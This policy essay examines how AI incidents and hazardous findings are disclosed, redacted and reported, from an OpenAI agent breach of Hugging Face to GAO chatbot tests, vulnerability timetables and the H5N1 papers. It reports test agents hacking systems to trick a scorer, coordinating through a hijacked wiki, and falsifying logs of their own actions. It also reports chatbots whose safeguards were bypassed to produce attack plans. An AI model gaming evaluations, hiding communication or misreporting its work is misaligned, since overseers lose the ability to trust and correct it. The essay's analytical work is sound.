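Limits on scope can hide more than redactions do. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved and why. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failure and the quality of the company's own investigation. The period they covered ended on 13 July, but agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. The San Francisco news site Mission Local quoted Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, who praised the report but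 said it did not really address OpenAI's organisational failures. METR disclosed these exclusions, but the public has only OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings.

Even so, the outsiders changed the public account of the incident. In July OpenAI had said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. It also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

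OpenAI's August report, published the same day as METR's, still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two reports also seem to differ on whether the agents falsified records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but an outsider would need the records to check.

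Readers can check the outline of the break-in fairly well because Hugging Face had its own logs and no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. For example, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Claims about the agents' motives are much harder to check because they depend on transcripts that only OpenAI and its guests have read.

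The way METR analysed those transcripts gives outsiders a good reason to want them. The researchers had far more text than they could read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR reported that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Another team could repeat the analysis with a different model if it had the transcripts.

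Delangue wants a law requiring companies to publish such records, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Publishing all of them would be risky because full transcripts of this attack would contain working attack steps and stolen credentials. Giving vetted researchers access would allow a second analysis with much less risk.

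Anyone who handles this material also needs AI models that will not block the work. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the analysis. It switched to a downloadable model on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI turned them off. A clearinghouse would need to arrange access to such models before its first serious case.

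### What governments received

California's reporting law played no part in this. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's clearinghouse, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. According to Mission Local, the law covers a limited set of events outside evaluations, and these agents were being tested when they broke out.

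LawAI found it "far from clear" whether the breach would trigger mandatory reporting under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the reporting threshold in any of the three states.

Under SB 53 the public could not have demanded to read a mandatory report anyway, so voluntary publication gave outsiders far more.

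That is weak evidence for relying on voluntary publication, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew about its own role. Disclosure went worse in other cases. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only after a newspaper asked. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

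European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about recent incidents before the public knew, the Reuters reporter Foo wrote on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had told them about the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic about models that had got into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

The Commission's AI Office later decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It asked both companies for more information, including on security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarised the report. So an agency that receives a report may still need powers to ask for what the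 company left out.

Commentators disagree about whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover this one, because nobody died and the attack did not disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously damage property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

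Another gap, according to The Next Web, is that the duty applies only to models on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. METR estimates that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market, for about 5%.

The Commission can also be secretive about harmless details. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this but would not say when. The date would show whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay. Keeping it secret could hardly prevent another attack, though it might help an inquiry or spare someone embarrassment.

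### Who controls redactions in outside evaluations

Developers decide what outside evaluators may publish about confidential material, although the terms have improved somewhat for evaluators. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 model in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it came out. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and said that no other report on its website had required such approval. Sato, a METR staff member, later said that the deletions were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none of them affected the conclusions.

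In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

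A company that can delete passages from a report but can't approve or veto it will find it harder to hide a bad result. But OpenAI's ground for deletion is confidentiality, which covers far more than dangerous details, including unflattering internal messages as well as working attacks. Anthropic's terms sound stricter, though much depends on what "narrow" means in a dispute and who settles it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. METR put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

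Stein-Perlman and colleagues had raised the same worry about rival laboratories, and it is plausible here. If AI systems are speeding up research, details of how they do it could help less careful companies move faster. The same details are worth a great deal of money to Anthropic as long as its rivals lack them. Safety and profit are both reasons to delete the details, so the deletion is little evidence of which one decided the matter.

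On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report and, despite the redactions, said that the company had understated the acceleration. Readers know METR's conclusion and that its best evidence is missing, but they cannot judge whether the evidence supports the estimate. A government reviewer with no stake in the market could read the full version and say whether each deletion was necessary, but neither company's announced terms give anyone that role.

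### The GAO tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates on behalf of the US Congress. In spring 2026 its staff covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack, and all four did. According to the summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), two of the chatbots provided information for a vehicle bomb designed to cause mass casualties. The other two provided information for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms.

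Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. In every case the safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but GAO's staff always got past them with common techniques. The staff then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check whether the plans were viable.

GAO's tests were only a demonstration, but they are a good model of the misuse reports a clearinghouse might receive, since GAO's files presumably contain prompts that defeat safeguards and plans that might work.

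GAO disclosed the kind of attack but not the plan. It states that the chatbots supplied specific targets, locations, timing and methods, but its written findings don't name a place or any target more specific than the grid, or describe the techniques that got past the safeguards. Someone planning an attack would learn that chatbots can help, which is an attention hazard, but little else. GAO evidently decided that Congress and the public needed to know this anyway.

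It is harder to explain why GAO names all four products but calls them Platforms A to D in its table of results. Readers can't tell which chatbot helped with which attack, so customers and legislators don't know which company to question about bombs or the grid. This could be a safety measure, since matching names to attacks would show an attacker which chatbot to try first, but the benefit seems small when GAO has already said that all four failed. The labels also keep any one company from being singled out in headlines, whether or not GAO intended that.

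GAO dated the report 16 October and released it 33 days later, on 18 November. GAO often holds a finished report for up to 30 days when the members of Congress who requested it ask for that. This practice is at least as likely to explain the gap as a delay for safety, perhaps to give the companies time to fix their safeguards. A delay counts as a safety measure only if someone used it to fix something, and GAO did not mention any fixes in its findings.

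In its summary of findings, GAO doesn't explain the letters or the missing details, or state whether a restricted version exists. GAO sometimes writes a sensitive report for officials and then publishes a version with parts removed, so Congress may have received more than the public did. GAO could clarify in one sentence whether a restricted version exists without helping an attacker.

Readers can check much less here than in the Hugging Face case. They can't repeat GAO's test without its prompts, though they could try their own, and the companies may well have changed their models since the spring. They also can't judge the plans, so they have to rely on GAO and its experts' judgment that the plans would have worked. That trust is reasonable, because GAO has no product to protect and a good reputation for accuracy, but no other party has its own records that it could use to contradict GAO,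 as METR did with OpenAI.

The most important claim in the summary is difficult to assess. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The obvious way to test this claim of uplift would be to give the same task to people who have only a search engine. In its summary, GAO doesn't mention such a comparison, how many experts judged the plans, or what standard they used. GAO could publish all of this safely, and it would help readers judge the danger more than a target or a prompt would.

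## Software vulnerabilities: publishing after a delay

People who work in software security have decades of experience with delayed publication. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit. Publishing it immediately helps attackers, but keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. Most of the industry has settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and later tells the public, on an agreed timetable.

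### How coordinated disclosure works

The process usually has five steps.

1. The finder privately sends the software's maker a description of the flaw, often with code that proves it is real.
2. An authorised organisation reserves a number for the flaw in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. Everyone involved can now refer to the flaw by number, while its public entry stays empty.
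3. The maker writes and tests a fix.
4. The maker releases the fix with a short public notice of the affected product, the versions and the severity, and the CVE entry is filled in.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, ideally once most users have installed the fix.

The CVE programme began in 1999 with US government funding and has hundreds of partner organisations in 40 countries, according to Castro's *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*. A clearinghouse could easily copy its practice of reserving a number for a record. The public would then know that the record exists, and could ask about it, before anyone has decided what it may reveal.

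### Project Zero's deadline

Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's makers 90 days to fix each flaw it finds. It follows a set rule to decide when to publish.

| Situation | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| The maker fixes the flaw within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| The maker doesn't fix it within 90 days | On day 90 |
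| The maker needs up to 14 more days and gets an extension | On day 120 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | After 7 days if there is no fix, otherwise 30 days after the fix |

The main reason for a fixed deadline is that a company that controls the publication date has little incentive to fix a flaw quickly. Project Zero also wants thorough fixes and wants users to install them. By January 2020, companies were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within 90 days, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*. Companies can therefore usually meet the deadline, though it may not be why they fixed the flaws that quickly.

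A rigid deadline can also hurt users. In January 2015 Google published details of a Windows flaw when its 90 days ran out, although Microsoft had planned to release a fix two days later. The 14-day extension now covers such cases.

In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial of an extra step at the start of the process. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline. The aim is that when the original developer fixes a flaw, companies that build the same code into their own products will adopt the fix sooner. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, Project Zero leaves out technical details, attack code and anything else that it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project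 Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

A clearinghouse could do the same with AI incidents. Within a week of receiving a report, it could publish the developer, the product, the date and the day it will decide what else to release. As described in the section on reporting laws, Californians currently have no right to any of this information, even though Apple's customers get it about unfixed flaws.

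### The Traffic Light Protocol

People who receive an early warning need to know whether they may pass it on. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) indicates this with a label on the document. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. The right-hand column shows how the TLP labels apply to the toxic gas case from the first section.

| Label | Who may read it | What it could cover |
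|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The recipe, for a few chemists who judge how dangerous it is |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The wording that got past the refusals, for the developer's safety team |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Advice on blocking the wording, for companies that build on the model |
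| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not public channels | A warning that such requests are getting through |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The month, the model, the arrest and the failure of the safeguards |

People use this form of tiered access because it is simple. The sender picks a label, and the recipient needs no clearance or contract to understand it. But the protocol includes no vetting and no penalty for ignoring a label, so it works only among people who already trust each other. Labels also don't expire, and the sender doesn't have to give a reason for choosing a particular label.

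FIRST states that TLP labels are not meant to affect freedom of information laws. An agency that labeled a report TLP:RED would still need a public records exemption to refuse a citizen's request for it.

### How publication affects fixes and attacks

People who set fixed deadlines assume that publicity makes companies work faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using early-2000s records from CERT, an American coordination centre for security flaws, and the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. The size of the effect may well have changed since then, but the direction is plausible.

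Attackers react to publication as well. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that, on average, flaws with a public fix drew more attacks than secret flaws or published flaws without a fix. When a company fixed a flaw that nobody had published before, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, probably because attackers could find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

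Keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect everyone, because some attackers may already know about it. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched data from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited flaws before they became public. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that were not previously known to have been exploited before disclosure. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

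A small number of targets were under attack for an average of ten months without a warning, and publication then exposed far more people to much cruder attacks. The sample is small and contains only flaws that somebody eventually published, so the true average could be longer. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that a delay is harmless. If one person has found a way to misuse a model, others may be using the same method while the clearinghouse waits.

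Attackers have also become much faster. For flaws first exploited after a fix came out, the security firm Mandiant put the average time between the fix and the first attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023.

AI models shorten the gap further because they can turn a brief notice into a working attack. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 published flaws. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them with the CVE description and 7% without it. This is a rare direct measurement of how much a few sentences of public text can help an attacker, though the set was small and the model is now very old.

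Newer models need much less information. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote attacks on known flaws from only a CVE number and a pointer to the code change that fixed the flaw. One of these attacks took under a day and cost less than $2,000. A skilled researcher would previously have needed days or weeks for each flaw.

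This weakens the case for holding back technical details once a fix is public, because the fix itself may give an attacker enough information. Carlini and colleagues advise users to install updates faster and software makers to release them faster. A clearinghouse also has reason to treat the "fix" field of an incident record more cautiously than might seem necessary.

The name of a product may also be more useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the runs produced several dozen findings at a total cost of under $20,000. Someone with a comparable model who learned that a small program had an unfixed flaw could look for it. Project Zero's early notices are probably still safe for something as large as macOS, because they hardly narrow the search, but I am less sure about a little-known library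 with a few thousand lines of code.

### Why AI flaws fit the timetable poorly

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) lists several with CVE numbers in the software around AI agents, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot. The maker can fix these flaws, and coordinated disclosure works as usual. The Artifactory flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in July is another example.

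A weakness in the model itself is harder to remove. The developer can block a particular wording or retrain the model to refuse more reliably, but a slightly different wording may still work. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, people can keep running the vulnerable version indefinitely. If the details can be published only after a complete fix, they might never be published. Accepting a partial fix could allow publication too early, for example when the developer has fixed its own service but thousands of people have downloaded copies of the vulnerable model.

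The weakness may also affect other companies' models. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues used small open models to develop text that defeats safeguards, then tried it on commercial models (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). It worked in about 88% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 2% on Claude 2. Those models are now obsolete, but the difference matters because a single developer's tests would not have revealed which of its rivals' models were vulnerable.

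*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind that for software security. It proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to every company the flaw may affect. A clearinghouse could run that infrastructure. However, each extra recipient could leak the report, so it would make sense to test a reported prompt on several models first and tell only the developers whose models fail.

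Nobody has a reliable way to predict which flaws will carry over. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, list this as an open research question. Their experts also warned that reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system. An agency that stored working attacks on every major model would be an obvious target.

A more fundamental difference is who can use a warning. In conventional security reporting, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, the victim is the operator of the attacked system. Publication helps operators protect themselves by installing the fix or switching the system off. In the toxic gas case, the potential victims are members of the public, who have no fix to install. Once the developers know the wording, publishing it would do little more to protect anyone. The argument for eventually releasing it has to be based on research and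 accountability, and giving vetted researchers access would serve much of that purpose.

A deadline could still put pressure on developers if it applied to publishing their response and not the method. After 90 days, the clearinghouse could disclose that a developer had received a report of failed safeguards on chemical weapons, and whether it had fixed the problem. If a severe flaw remained unfixed, the clearinghouse might have to withhold the model's name for longer.

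The wording would need a review date instead of a release date. On that date, staff could retest the wording on current models and popular downloadable ones, then decide whether to publish it. The recipe would stay secret regardless of the results.

### How Anthropic handled the flaws its models found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. Over 99% of them had no fix yet, so Carlini and colleagues described many only in general terms. They admitted this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published cryptographic commitments to compensate.

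A cryptographic commitment lets a company keep a file private now and prove later that it hasn't changed it. The company runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string or make a different file that gives the same string. The company can publish the string now and the file next year. Anyone can then run the function on the file and check that the result matches the published string.

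The method is weak when a file's contents are easy to guess. If a file contained only a developer's name and a date, an outsider could try every likely combination until one produced the same hash. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document it was made from within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic has since extended the practice to a public ledger on its disclosure dashboard, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Before Anthropic tells a program's maintainers about a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After the report, it also shows the severity and the date of discovery. The program's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list, so the company can't remove an embarrassing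 finding without leaving a record.

The dates are less trustworthy than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed a hash. An outsider can be sure only that the file existed by the time someone outside the company saw its hash. A commitment also doesn't prove that the file is accurate or that the company listed everything it knew.

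Even so, this would be an easy improvement for a clearinghouse. It could add a random string to each incident report and publish a hash of the result on the day the report arrived. Citizens would then know how many reports the agency had and when it got them. A court or inspector who later opened a report could check that neither the agency nor the developer had rewritten it.

The ledger also shows that a fixed timetable works badly when AI finds vulnerabilities in such large numbers. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. Some of the rest may be false alarms. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without that review.

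Publishing every unfixed flaw after 90 days would give attackers a very long list of targets. Waiting for every fix would remove the pressure that Arora and colleagues measured, though pressure probably speeds up a volunteer with dozens of new reports less than it does a company that has ignored one. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its AI agents find in other companies' software. When OpenAI introduced its approach in June 2025, it avoided choosing between a fixed deadline and waiting for every fix by leaving its timelines open-ended by default.

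Around June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being published, and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. It also argued that Anthropic's policy contradicted itself about when publication was due. The ten may still have been within the 135-day outer limit that Carlini and colleagues had set. By November the dashboard listed 95 public CVE records out of 230 assigned, but its headline figures did not include the number of overdue findings. A clearinghouse with a backlog should publish that number, since it is the easiest way to tell whether publication has been delayed or refused.

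Project Glasswing had confidentiality rules that its partners had initially requested. Anthropic loosened them in May so that partners could share important findings more widely, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme left most of them out, The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports. A company that chooses who gets an early warning can easily miss people who need one.

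### The lattice papers and the unpublished discoveries

AI models have also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. These weaknesses are harder to fix than software flaws because fixing them may require replacing a method that much of the internet uses.

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them. The OECD's monitor filed the event, under the title *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had occurred.

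On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a leading approach to protecting data from future quantum computers. One describes a new quantum attack on the type of lattice used in two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice systems.

Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group found that the attack needs far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to carry it out. Publishing therefore gave attackers almost no help, although CIRG expects others to improve the attack.

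The experts' two-week head start allowed rumours to spread, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the main encryption methods in use today (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Publication largely settled what Anthropic had found, because outsiders could then read the attack themselves and estimate the resources it required.

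Two days later, the American agencies' *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* said that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

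On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels.

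Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

In the meantime, outsiders had tried to work out the answer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance listed encryption methods that operators should find and remove, including some that websites commonly use. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that ordinary computers might be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common method. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), the security firm Bitsight read the list as an inventory checklist, not as evidence that anyone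 had broken anything. Both readings remain guesses, but they show how hard it is to tell people what to replace without hinting at what is weak.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the partial secrecy caused panic and could lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. He notes that the experts who knew the details had apparently promised not to discuss them. NIST (2026), the agency responsible for civilian standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum methods but named none of the older algorithms at risk. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and shares in security companies rose as investors tried to interpret the warnings.

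There is still a good case for withholding the methods. A method for breaking cryptography in use could help attackers enormously, and no quick fix exists. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Publication might not be safe even then, because someone who has recorded encrypted messages could decrypt them later if the weakness affects the way they were protected. Updates cannot protect those recordings, which stay vulnerable like a model's released weights.

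Secrecy may not last that long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, although they haven't said whether these were the same ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. A delay therefore has to give people time to change their systems, which they can do only if they get a clear warning. The agencies and companies could have issued the 5 December explanation on 2 December, since it contains nothing that would help an attacker, and this would have ended the confusion with the lattice papers sooner.

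The case for withholding the dates of discovery is much weaker. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates. A date might hint at which model found a weakness, and so at how capable a model an adversary would need, but that risk seems small. The companies also don't mention a cryptographic commitment, such as a published hash of each finding. A hash would have revealed nothing about the method, and would have let outsiders check years later what the companies knew in December 2026.

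## Bird flu and protein design: redacted papers and tiered access

Delaying publication does little to reduce the risk from hazardous biology, which often has no equivalent of a software update. If an editor thinks a method for making a virus spread more easily is too dangerous to print, they have to withhold it indefinitely or find a way to give it only to people who need it.

In 2011 American officials tried and failed to arrange tiered access to two papers on bird flu. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a study of how companies screen DNA orders, with a system already in place to control access to the sensitive parts.

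### The request to redact the bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each reported that their laboratories had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely passed between people. The experiments suggested that it could become able to spread more easily among them. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

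The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused, reviewed the papers that autumn. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, its 22 voting members and about two dozen others spent five and a half weeks on them, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with selected people.

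The board asked *Science* to delete specific mutations as well as methods. It made the request verbally on 30 November and in writing the next day, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the request public on 20 December. The board could only advise, so the journals were free to publish at once, but both chose to wait.

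The request came late, after Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September and then to journalists. Anyone who followed the news already knew that a laboratory had made H5N1 spread between mammals, but redaction could still protect the data.

### The search for a way to share the full text

The board wanted the missing details to reach scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them. For example, teams that monitor flu in poultry could then check whether the same mutations were appearing naturally. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for sending them the text.

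Both editors were mainly concerned about scientists' access to the omitted details. Bruce Alberts of *Science* said that his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked. Philip Campbell of *Nature* called the recommendations unprecedented and said that full details of flu research were essential for public health, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota.

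The law made such a plan difficult. If a federal agency held the full papers, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and its exemptions probably did not cover unclassified research of this kind. American export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technical information abroad, generally exempt published research. Withholding the details could remove that exemption, so officials might have needed licences to share them with foreign scientists. Most H5N1 outbreaks were in Asia and Egypt, so scientists there were among those who most needed the information.

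There was also a diplomatic problem, because countries with outbreaks send virus samples to laboratories abroad and expect something in return. On 30 December 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) expressed concern that the new research could undermine that year's international agreement on sharing samples and benefits, in a statement listed in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). A country that had supplied a virus would probably resent having to ask the US government for the results.

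In February 2012 the WHO brought together flu experts, the two authors and representatives of the journals in Geneva. The group preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full, because it saw no workable way to distribute the redacted parts quickly enough.

### The reversal and the Dutch export licence

Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

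In April the NIH director accepted the advice. NIH said the board had considered clarifications in the manuscripts, the views of more flu biologists, unpublished epidemiological data and security information, and had found the results directly applicable to flu surveillance. It is hard to tell how much this new evidence mattered compared with the failure to find a way to share the details. By March the members had little practical choice but to recommend full publication or none, and some who voted to publish might have preferred a redacted version if a working access system had existed.

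On 29 March the US government also launched a policy for overseeing research of this kind, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The policy required agencies to look for such risks in the projects they funded, so that they would find them before a paper reached a journal.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper at the start of May (Devitt, 2012, *After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day*). Fouchier's took longer, partly because the Dutch government held that sending the revised paper to an American journal meant exporting sensitive technology, which required a licence under European Union rules. Fouchier objected to the principle but applied, and the government granted the licence in late April. *Science* published the paper in June, almost seven months after the board's first request.

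Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government, finding that the EU's exemption for basic scientific research did not apply. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a licence. An AI clearinghouse could face the same question if it wanted to send a weapons recipe or a working cyberattack to a foreign counterpart. It would need to settle it before an emergency, since even a willing government took weeks to approve one paper.

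### What the two sides disagreed about

Supporters of redaction feared that terrorists would use the methods, or that other laboratories would copy the experiments and let a virus escape. Restricted access does less to prevent an escape. Checking applicants' identities and motives can exclude a terrorist, but a respectable laboratory with poor containment would probably pass.

Opponents argued that secrecy would slow down the people trying to prevent a pandemic. In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011), the virologist Vincent Racaniello added that the best experiments often come from scientists nobody has heard of. If he is right, officials cannot list everyone who needs the details, because some of those people have not yet thought of the experiment. Any scheme that grants access based on reputation could also exclude these little-known scientists.

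The surveillance argument was strongest for the list of mutations, because a team monitoring poultry can compare a new sample with the list without knowing how to repeat the ferret experiments. But the mutations were also a large part of the hazard, and they might not have stayed secret for long if shared with the hundreds of people in many countries who would have needed them.

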